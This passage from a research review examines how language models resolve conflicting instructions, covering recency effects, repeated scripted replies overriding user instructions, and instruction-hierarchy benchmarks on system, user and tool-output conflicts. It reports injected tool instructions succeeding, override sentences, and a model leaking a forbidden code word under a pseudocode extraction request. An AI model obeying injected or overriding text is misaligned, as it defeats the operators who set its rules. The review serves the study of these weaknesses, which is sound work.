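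The Qwen3 models followed the later instruction 17 to 29 points less often when both instructions came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that models may read an instruction after the task as a correction to it. This could also explain the effect of message boundaries, since people often use a new message to change an earlier request, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

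Post-training may strengthen the effect of recency. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measured how much earlier occurrences of a word raised its probability. The increase did not fade with distance in seven base models, but it tended to fade in the eight instruction-tuned models.

Order also matters less when a model strongly prefers one option. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that order effects were rarer in larger models, which had more definite preferences. It argues that models have learned to express indifference by always choosing the option in a certain position. A fixed position bias could produce the same pattern. If one position adds 0.5 to an option's log odds and the other subtracts 0.5, swapping two equally attractive options changes the probability of choosing either one between 38% and 62%. If the model prefers one option by 4 in log odds, the same swap changes the probability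 of choosing it only between 97% and 99%.

### Why position matters at all

Language models generate text using causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The first document in a prompt therefore affects how the network processes the second, but not the reverse. As *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains, early tokens can also influence the output through more intermediate tokens than later ones can.

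A four-token example shows how this builds up. Suppose every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, each of the four tokens contributes 25% to the last position. After two layers, the first contributes ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 52%, and the others contribute 27%, 15% and 6%. The first token's share grows because the first layer has already mixed it into all the others. Real networks do not spread attention evenly, and they carry each token's information forward separately, which weakens the effect. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal attention favours early positions more as layers are added.

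Position encodings, which give the network information about where tokens stand, work against this. Some types reduce attention as the distance between two tokens grows, which favours recent text. Training strengthens this preference because, in most documents, the words just before a gap are the best guide to what fills it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that the recency effect matched how often the training task required recently seen information. When the task required items from the whole list equally, a network that reads in one direction favoured the beginning, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not.

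The balance between these forces is hard to predict. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured it in ordinary short texts and found that the influence of recent words grew from layer to layer, while that of the first words stayed weak. We would expect the opposite from causal attention alone. The architecture explains why order can matter, but it does not determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows.

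### Recency in training

The order of training data can also leave traces in a model. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one that the model would not know from pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each. They then asked the model about the invented names, using wordings that were not in the fine-tuning data, and recorded its activations.

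The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the probe on names not used to train it, so it could not have memorised them. Matching the groups on the size of the activations or the model's confidence did not remove the signal. In a version with two groups, they fine-tuned the model to report which group a name came from, and it answered correctly for about 80% of new names.

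A group's position on the line reflects both how recently and how much the model was trained on it. Training again on an early group moved it to the most recent end, so the latest exposure affects its position more than the first. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards that end. After 30 further passes through all six groups shuffled together, the probe still separated the first and last groups with about 63% accuracy, although the model had by then seen both equally recently.

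These results show that information about training order is available inside the network, but not that it affects which answer the model gives. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use it in normal operation. Each person's facts were consistent, so no earlier answer competed with a later one. Post-training, which comes after pretraining, reversed Pythia-6.9B's preference for remembered capitals. But it also used different kinds of text, so the reversal cannot isolate the effect of timing either.

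A direct test would use the same principle as the six reviews. One stage of training would teach a model that invented people were born in Egypt, and a later stage would teach, equally often, that they were born in France. For half the people, the countries would be swapped. Frequency would then favour neither answer, and the log odds of the later one would measure the effect of training recency. The researchers could then remove the direction that encodes training order. If the model still preferred the later answer, the preference would have to come from something else, such as later updates to the weights partly overwriting the earlier answer.

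## An instruction against a repeated pattern

A conversation can contain both an instruction and examples of the assistant ignoring it. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many such examples it takes before a model stops following the instruction.

One trial begins with a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The user then asks it to answer every question in the conversation with "USA", and asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The researchers wrote the assistant's reply, which is "EU". The user asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the scripted reply is "EU" again. After eight such replies, the user asks for the atomic number of carbon, and the model writes its own answer for the first time. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

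Camassa and Shiller varied the number of scripted replies, N, over twelve values from 1 to 50. They tested 13 models under 13 conditions, with 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, condition and N, or about 71,000 trials. The models always produced their most probable token. Five conditions had fixed outputs, such as "The earth is round" against "The earth is flat". The other eight were tasks, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies translated it into French, or answering in JavaScript when they used Python. The instruction was always in a user message, so the ranking of system prompts above user messages did not affect the results.

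Averaged over all values of N, the models followed the instruction in 27% of fixed-output trials and 43% of task trials. Individual models ranged from 1% to 99% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 70% on tasks. The table shows seven of them. Here the crossover is the smallest N tested at which a model followed the instruction in half the trials or fewer, so it resembles the crossover point in the belief-dynamics formula.

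| Model | Fixed outputs: average | Fixed outputs: crossover | Tasks: average | Tasks: crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

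On fixed outputs, nine of the 13 models had crossed over by the third scripted reply. (The paper's text says six models were still above 50% then, but its table shows only four.) The averages weight short conversations heavily, because half of the twelve values of N the researchers chose are 8 or lower. An average over every length from 1 to 50 would be lower for most models.

The crossover alone can also mislead. On tasks, GPT-5.2 crossed over much later than Claude Opus 4.6 but followed the instruction less often on average. It must therefore have done worse in short conversations and declined more slowly.

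The fixed-output results had no significant correlation with two measures of general ability, a test of difficult science questions and a standard test of instruction-following. Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 scripted replies, and Camassa and Shiller do not settle on an explanation. The two Llama models were the only ones that did worse on tasks than on fixed outputs.

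### When the instruction agrees with training

In some trials, the instruction asked for an answer that post-training or factual knowledge already favours, such as "I love being helpful", while the scripted replies gave the opposite answer. Other trials swapped the two. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the instruction agreed with training and 6% when it did not. Across all models, the averages were 32% and 18% for statements about helpfulness, and 33% and 23% for statements about the earth's shape.

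Three models account for most of this difference. The gap was 81 points in Claude Opus, 28 in Claude Sonnet and 22 in GPT-5.2, but no more than 11 in any other model. It was also less consistent when the models had to work a like or dislike of being helpful into a longer answer. There the gap averaged 4 points, and Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

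Claude might refuse to write "The earth is flat" regardless of the earlier replies. If so, part of the 81-point gap reflects reluctance to obey the instruction rather than the effect of the pattern. Measuring that reluctance separately would require trials with no scripted replies (N = 0), which the experiment did not include.

### Why varied answers help

The tasks differ from the fixed outputs because the model has to use the question and because its answers vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these properties in three models. In one new condition, the user asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the scripted reply was always "economics". In two others, the user asked for one to three sentences about a random animal or a random geographical topic, regardless of the question, and the scripted replies were about the other subject.

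| Instruction | Uses the question | Answers vary | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "USA" | No | No | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | Yes | Hardly | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | No | Yes | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about an animal | No | Yes | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| The eight original tasks | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied answers made the instruction much more robust, while having to use the question made little difference. Llama showed the reverse, scoring lowest on varied answers.

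The varied answers were also longer, so length could explain some of the gain. In the original conditions, four of the five fixed outputs were short sentences, and models followed those instructions 26.5% of the time on average. The overall mean implies about 30% for the fifth, the single word "USA", which suggests that a few extra words do not help. But the new answers were longer than "The earth is round". A clean test would have the scripted replies repeat the same long passage.

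### Reasoning as a partial protection

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning before each answer. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average from 17% to 64% on fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% on tasks. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on tasks. The 17% comes from the paper's table on reasoning. Its main table gives 10% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, and both tables above use that figure.

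Hermes's written reasoning shows several ways it can still fail. In one trial, the user had asked for translations into Russian, but 43 scripted replies were in French. Hermes noticed the conflict, decided the user had probably meant French, and answered in French. In another, it was supposed to say "I hate being helpful" but concluded that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements. In both trials, Hermes treated the earlier replies as evidence about the situation, which is not unreasonable if one takes them to be genuine.

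A third case is harder to explain this way. After eight replies of "EU", Hermes reasoned that these were mistakes it needed to correct and that the response should be "USA", but it then answered "EU". This shows that a model can reason correctly and then give an answer that contradicts its reasoning, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

If models treat scripted replies as evidence of what the user wants, telling them about the script should help. Camassa and Shiller tried this with six models, and five followed the instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B improved most, from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, which the researchers attribute to noise in a small sample. A 48-point drop seems too large for that, given 15 trials at each of several lengths. The warning also named the rival output, which may have made that output more salient.

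*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning can make models less likely to meet the constraints in ordinary prompts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning reduced attention to the constraints, and the drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse. The prompts in the study contained no rival pattern for the model to detect, so reasoning had less to correct.

### Post-training and self-prediction

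OLMo's developers publish its weights after each stage of post-training, so Camassa and Shiller could compare the stages. After training on example responses alone, the 32-billion-parameter model followed the instruction 4% of the time on both fixed outputs and tasks. Training on ranked pairs of responses raised the rate to 11% on fixed outputs and 22% on tasks. Further training on problems with checkable answers brought no improvement. The gain from ranked pairs was largest in short conversations. With one scripted reply, it raised the fixed-output rate from 43% to 85%, but by 16 replies the rate had fallen to zero for all three versions of the model.

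The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, but Meta gave version 3.3 more extensive instruction tuning. After 50 scripted replies, version 3.3 followed fixed-output instructions 95% of the time, and version 3.1 followed them 49% of the time. Post-training can apparently make a large difference, though neither comparison shows which training examples were responsible.

In a separate test on fixed outputs, the researchers asked each model to predict, just before the final question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been right 73% of the time, because models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Models that nearly always followed the pattern predicted this correctly. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction in 93% of trials but predicted that it would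 in only 14%.

Asking for a prediction also changed how often the models followed the instruction, raising GPT-5.2's rate from 10% to 33% and lowering Claude Sonnet's from 41% to 14%. The request restated both behaviours near the end of the conversation, so it brought both the instruction and the competing pattern closer to the answer.

### Induction heads and task representations

Camassa and Shiller suggest that two mechanisms compete. One is copying by induction heads, which promote whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In the "USA" trial, every assistant turn opens with the same marker, and "EU" has followed it every time. At the last marker, an induction head can therefore promote "EU", and each scripted reply adds another match. When the replies vary, different words follow the marker, so copying supports any one of them less consistently.

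The other mechanism represents the task as a whole. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a small set of attention heads whose outputs carry information about a demonstrated task. Adding these heads' average outputs gives a function vector. Inserting this vector into the network while it processes a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task. Camassa and Shiller propose that longer answers rely more on such representations and so resist repetition better. This is their interpretation, since they measured only the models' answers, not their attention heads.

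Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they showed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. To find function-vector heads, they gave the model demonstrations with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average output from correct demonstrations. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

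In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads and tested the models on tasks with ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

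These results fit two distinct mechanisms, but they raise a difficulty for Camassa and Shiller's account. Fifty scripted translations into French are demonstrations of a task, so function-vector heads should represent that task and support the pattern. A representation of the whole task would then support both the pattern and the instruction, and it is unclear why the model should follow the instruction more often. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that models use partly different heads for instructions and demonstrations, so a network could represent "translate into Russian" and "translate into French" at once. Nobody has yet reported disabling these heads in the instruction-against-pattern test.

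Copying can also affect longer answers. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act step by step in games, shopping sites and similar environments. Each token of a new response attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier responses. Total attention to those responses grew as the history lengthened, while attention to the user's messages stayed roughly stable.

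Wan and colleagues then tried periodically deleting all but the latest round of the history. Across eight environments, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9. Always keeping only the last six rounds gave 64.9. Shorter histories also contain fewer distractions, so these gains do not prove that imitation caused the poor results. In this setting, the benefit of deleting old rounds outweighed the loss of information.

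### Repetition or distance

Adding scripted replies strengthens the pattern but also moves the instruction further from the final answer, so Camassa and Shiller's test, which goes from one reply to 50, cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of recency. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the conversation's length fixed and changing only what the earlier replies contain.

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, did this with 28 instructions, such as starting every response with "Indeed" or never using a certain word. They filled each conversation with questions and answers, and edited the answers so that either all or none of them followed the instruction. They also varied whether the instruction appeared only at the start, in every user message or not at all. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B's final answer followed the instruction.

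| Earlier answers | Instruction appears | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it | At the start | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Follow it | Never | 50.7% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Break it | At the start | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |
| Break it | In every user message | 75.7% | 53.2% | 31.4% |
| Break it | Never | 17.1% | 12.9% | 8.6% |

Lengthening the conversation from 10 to 50 turns reduced compliance by 6 points when the earlier answers followed the instruction and by 43 points when they broke it. Distance from the instruction therefore cannot explain most of the larger decline. Distance may still matter, because answers that follow the instruction also demonstrate it, which can compensate for the distance. Even without any instruction, these demonstrations produced 59.3% compliance at 50 turns.

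The fourth row is a stricter test of recency. The last copy of the instruction was in the same message as the final question, closer to the answer than any of the bad examples. Compliance at 50 turns was still only 31.4%. But every earlier copy was followed by an answer that broke it, so the conversation also contained repeated examples of ignoring the instruction. A cleaner design would state the instruction only once, in the final message.

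The size of the effect depends on the model. In Gemma 2 27B, compliance at 50 turns was 63.6% after good answers and 42.5% after bad ones, a much smaller gap than Llama's. All four models in the study are now old, and none had more than 70 billion parameters.

Even a short pattern can override an instruction. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's redefinition test, one later sentence could reverse an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse". A sentence that used "mouse" in place of "letter" reversed the redefinition, while one that used "letter" where "mouse" would normally appear left it almost unchanged. Both kinds of sentence came between the instruction and the test, so the extra distance could not have caused the reversal.

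Robinette and colleagues also tested how models recover from one bad answer. They placed it five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation and let the model write the answers in between. In 50-turn conversations, Gemma 2 27B's final answer followed the instruction only 31.8% of the time without intervention. Repeating the instruction after each bad answer raised this to 76.4%, while replacing the bad answers with corrected versions raised it only to 40.0%. This suggests that the pattern in the history is not all that matters. Llama 3 70B complied 76.1% of the time without intervention.

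### Drift in long conversations

In ordinary use, the model writes all of its earlier answers itself. If it breaks an instruction once, that answer becomes an example for the next turn. Models can therefore gradually stop following an instruction that nobody has contradicted.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) measured how well 11 models followed constraints over simulated conversations of 50 turns. The constraints came from real users and included avoiding pronouns. With a single constraint, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, lost at most 12% with one constraint.

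When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore does not by itself prevent a model from following an instruction. But a new constraint is recent and the model has not yet broken it, so either or both of these could explain the recovery. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, perhaps because answers written under the old constraint formed a competing pattern.

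Another explanation for drift is that an instruction receives a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that proposed this after finding substantial drift within eight rounds of conversation. The growing attention to the model's own answers that Wan and colleagues observed would have a similar effect. In a long conversation where every answer follows the instruction, this dilution should still weaken the instruction's influence, whereas imitation should help to maintain it. Llama 3 70B's small decline in such conversations suggests that imitation is the stronger influence in that model.

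A model that breaks an instruction once can still follow it later. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that a coding agent's odds of following an instruction fell by an average of 5.6% with each function it wrote. If that rate were constant, an agent that began at 90% compliance would be at about 84% after ten functions and 74% after twenty. The actual decline was uneven. After the first omission, agents still complied 55% of the time, so they had not simply switched to a new pattern.

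Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departure from their original instructions settled at a finite level instead of growing indefinitely. For example, suppose each turn adds two units of drift and the model corrects a fifth of the accumulated drift. Drift then approaches ten units, where the correction equals the addition. In the paper's experiments, reminders of the goal lowered the level at which drift settled. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that in earlier tests with accumulating requirements, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Llama's 31.4% after 49 bad answers suggests that a reminder is much less effective once the conversation contains many answers that ignore the instruction.

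## System prompts against user messages

In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the instruction always came from the user. Developers can also give instructions, in the system message, and these can conflict with the user's. For example, a developer might explicitly ask for every answer in lower case, and a user might then explicitly ask for capitals.

The instruction hierarchy resolves such conflicts by rank. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs, and trains its models to follow an instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. Most of the studies below use only one level above the user, which they call "system".

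*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this danger by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposes that models similarly defer to more privileged instructions. An operating system enforces its privileges, so a program cannot gain access by wording its request more forcefully. A language model, however, has only a learned tendency to defer, which competes with its other learned tendencies.

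### Role labels as learned cues

In the Llama 3 format, each message begins with the word "system" or "user" between two markers. The model processes both kinds of message with the same weights, so it gives priority to system messages only if training has taught it to.

Such training can apparently instead teach a model to resist a type of sentence, whether it comes from the user or the system. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the 2024 proposal. They then gave it system messages that said when to refuse, and added a sentence to either the user or the system message telling it to ignore those constraints. A model that respects roles should disregard this sentence in a user message but obey it in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2%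 when it was in the system message. The original model was more sensitive to the role, refusing 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second.

The researchers next fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either data or an instruction. In one example, the system message was an instruction to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical". This training raised the model's resistance to one set of attacks from 10% to 90%. But when the researchers swapped the system and user messages, the model's outputs barely changed. It had learned to follow certain types of task, largely regardless of whether they appeared in the system message or the user message.

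Adding exchanged examples to the training data helped, but the model also relied on another shortcut, obeying whatever was nearest the beginning of the text. In a password-checking test, its success rate fell from 100% to below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main instruction. Inserting blank tokens, or changing only the position numbers given to the network, also gradually weakened the instruction's effect.

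These shortcuts are unsurprising given conditional frequency. If the system message comes first in every training example, its position predicts which instruction to obey just as well as its label does, so the training data does not favour relying on the label over the position.

### One conflict in both directions

Suppose a model replies in lower case 60% of the time when the system message asks for lower case and the user asks for capitals. The model might seem to favour the system message slightly. Now exchange the two instructions, and suppose it follows the system message's request for capitals only 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

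Let S be the advantage of the system message's instruction over the user's, in log odds, and F the model's preference for lower case. The first test measures S + F, which is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4. The second measures S − F, which is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. Therefore

S = (0.4 − 2.2)/2 = −0.9

F = (0.4 + 2.2)/2 = 1.3

The model favours the user message by 0.9, but the first test did not show this because the model also favours lower case. Gao and Gao used the same calculation to separate the effect of demonstrations from the effect of word meaning.

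S still combines several influences. The system message's instruction has a different role label, but it also comes first, is further from the answer and is in a separate message. To isolate the effect of the label, an experimenter has to change only the label and keep the wording, order and message boundaries the same.

### How often the system message wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict and five others, including English against French and at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They combined each pair of requirements with 100 writing tasks and put each requirement in the system message in turn, with the other in the user message. With only one requirement present, the six models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the requirements conflicted, the models followed the system message 9.6% (Qwen-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. Adding "You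 must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on simple prompts, but no model became reliable.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in 13 models on nine tasks, which also included conflicts with tool outputs. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9% without a hierarchy of messages to 70.0% with conflicting instructions, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 92.3% to 14.0%. These conflicts may be harder than usual because the researchers chose instructions that seemed likely to confuse models, partly by trying them out.

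Wording had a large effect, although under the hierarchy it should not matter. On text-generation tasks, the average score was 28.3% when both instructions were worded plainly. A stricter system instruction raised it to 50.6%, while a stricter user instruction lowered it to 10.4%. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message raised Llama 3.1 70B's overall score only from 14.0% to 17.1%.

Newer models do much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user and 1,824 between user and tool output. On average, the configurations followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of the system-user conflicts and 69.6% of the user-tool conflicts. The table shows six of the configurations.

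| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Grok's scores show that a model can defer to the system message and still obey instructions planted in a tool output. Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. Models followed system rules about topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but followed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

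Part of the improvement since the earlier studies may come from differences between the tests. Many system rules in the newer benchmark are prohibitions, so a model can pass by refusing the user's request, whereas the models in Geng and colleagues' tests had to write a full reply in the required form. Wording again affected compliance, which rose from 78.3% with a plainly stated rule to 93.2% when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A third version, which also prescribed the wording of the refusal, scored 85.0%, but a model that followed the rule could still fail by refusing in different words.

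According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August 2026 figures show GPT-5.6 Sol failing on about 0.05% of attempts by a simulated user to override higher-ranked instructions, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material from tools. An automated attacker wrote the simulated user's attacks, so the 0.05% does not measure how often the model would side with a user who just wanted a different format.

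### Favoured formats and social labels

Geng and colleagues also measured which requirement models tend to follow when neither has priority. They put both requirements in one user message and averaged the results over the two orders. All six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and avoid certain words rather than include them. In the worked example's terms, F was positive for lower case in every model.

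The researchers suggest that models prefer lower case because it is more common in training text. Replies written entirely in lower case are unusual, but most individual words appear far more often in lower case than in capitals. The preference might reflect how common the words are rather than how common the whole format is, though the study did not count either the words or the formats. Other preferences varied between models. For example, Qwen-7B strongly favoured short answers, while Llama-8B favoured long ones.

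In another test, Geng and colleagues replaced the roles with social labels inside a single user message. They attributed the two requirements to a CEO and an intern, a *Nature* paper and a blog, or most experts and a minority. The table shows how often models followed the higher-status source, among replies that met exactly one requirement.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
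|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies from pretraining influence models more than system and user roles do, but the table supports this less clearly than it seems to. The researchers varied the order and gave each label to each requirement, so a label with no influence would score about 50%. By that standard, the CEO label hardly affected Qwen-7B, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. The arrangement of system and user messages had a much larger effect on Qwen-7B, but it favoured the user. Only the majority label clearly worked as intended in all three models.

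### Authority or position

The system message usually comes first and the user's message last, so a model that favours recent text would appear to be disobeying the system message. Neither IHEval nor IH-Benchmark tests the same instructions in both orders, or changes their roles while keeping the text the same. Their scores measure how often models follow the hierarchy in the usual layout, but not how much the role itself contributes.

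In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that contribution in eight models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, tested each pair in both directions, and used 50 tasks and several wordings, for 114,800 prompts per model. Every model met at least 94% of the requirements when there was no conflict. With a conflict, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

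As a control, the researchers put the same two requirements in one user message and recorded how often the model followed the first:

system effect = share following the system message − share following the first instruction in one user message

| Model | System effect (percentage points) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 | Hierarchy |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 | Hierarchy |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 | Hierarchy |
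| Gemma-3-27B | +2 | No effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 | No effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 | Anti-hierarchy |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 | Anti-hierarchy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 | Anti-hierarchy |

Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the method because its format has no system role. It adds the system text to the user's message, so the two layouts are nearly identical and the effect should be close to zero. In Camassa and Shiller's test, Llama 3.3 70B kept following a user's instruction after 50 contrary replies, so that kind of persistence does not imply deference to the system role.

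The "anti-hierarchy" label may be misleading, because the control changes the role but also moves the two instructions from separate messages into one. When Laddha and colleagues split two user-role instructions into separate messages, the first one's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. A drop that large could produce all three negative results even if the models gave the system role no weight. It would also mean that the positive results are too low. For gpt-oss-20b, the only model in both studies, the drop was 23 points, so the effect of the role could be nearer 43 points than 20.

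Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of the message role more directly. They sent a policy either as a real system message or as user text labelled as the operator's policy, keeping the wording and order the same. An opposing instruction came from the user, a tool or a saved note. In OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, which use a developer message for this purpose, a policy placed last won 88% of conflicts when sent in the real role and 54% to 63% when sent as labelled user text. Recency also mattered in these models, since moving the policy from first to last while keeping the real role raised the share of conflicts it won by 12 to 20 points.

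These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction, so they can overstate how often a model obeys. When the policy came first, gpt-oss-20b followed it in 63% of the replies that followed either instruction but only 35% of all usable replies, because the model often took no action.

In the Qwen models, the real system role lowered the policy's share by 5 to 38 points on average when the policy came first. The drop was largest in tasks with tools, where gpt-oss showed it too. No model showed it in formatting tasks, which had no tools. The chat formats list the available tools in the system or developer message, so using the real role also puts the policy next to that list. The drop may therefore come from the list rather than the role.

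Some of these models can follow a ranking better when the prompt states it. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lower number takes precedence. Qwen3.5-122B with reasoning followed this rule in 95% of the replies that obeyed one instruction over the other. When a system policy came first and conflicted with a later instruction, the model followed the policy only 37% of the time.

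*IHDec* (2026) moved the system message to the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply. It reports that when the model failed to follow the system message, user messages and other lower-ranked text still had more influence than the system message did, and concludes that recency does not explain this. But the other text would be expected to have more influence in cases where the model had already failed to follow the system message. The result shows that such failures can occur with the system message last, but measuring the effect of recency would require knowing whether they became rarer.

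### Distance from the system message

In a longer conversation, the system message is also further from the reply. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told Gemma-4-31B in a system message to answer only in English, inserted some harmless chat, and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange, and never after eight. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, it answered almost perfectly at every length, so it could still find the rule and recognise the conflict even when its replies broke the rule.

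In a related comparison, IHEval measured how often models followed a formatting rule in the system message. The average was 79.6% when one earlier exchange agreed with the rule, 59.5% when that exchange conflicted with it, and 17.7% when the current user message conflicted too. When the current user message contained the rule and only the earlier exchange conflicted with it, the average was 84.2%. Models thus tended to follow the current message whether or not it agreed with the system's rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 84.2% result to instruction tuning, which teaches models to accept a user's change of mind. This habit is useful when two user messages conflict, but it could easily extend to conflicts with a system message.

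The reasoning that some models write before answering can show where a failure began. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three kinds of failure: overlooking an instruction, ranking the instructions wrongly, and ranking them correctly but then breaking the rule in the reply. In formatting conflicts, longer conversations mostly increased the number of overlooked instructions in Gemma and Qwen3.6-35B. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules mostly occurred after it had ranked the instructions correctly. In one such case, the system message prohibited revealing the code word "noragrets", and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning mentioned the ban, but its reply included the word.

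### Internal signals of which instruction will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system message or the user message when the two conflicted. The model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. The probe used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. With equal numbers of both outcomes, the probe was right 97% of the time. A classifier given only the pair of requirements, their wording and which message contained each was right 80% of the time, so the activations contained information about the outcome that these features did not provide. Probes reached 95% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 93% in gpt-oss-20b.

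As the researchers acknowledge, a model that is about to write JSON must represent that in some way, so successful prediction does not show that it compared the two sources' authority. Their transfer tests suggest there may be no single signal for authority. Probes trained on one category of requirement and tested on another averaged 50% accuracy in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss, compared with 50% for guessing. Within a category, accuracy averaged 68% and 65%, respectively.

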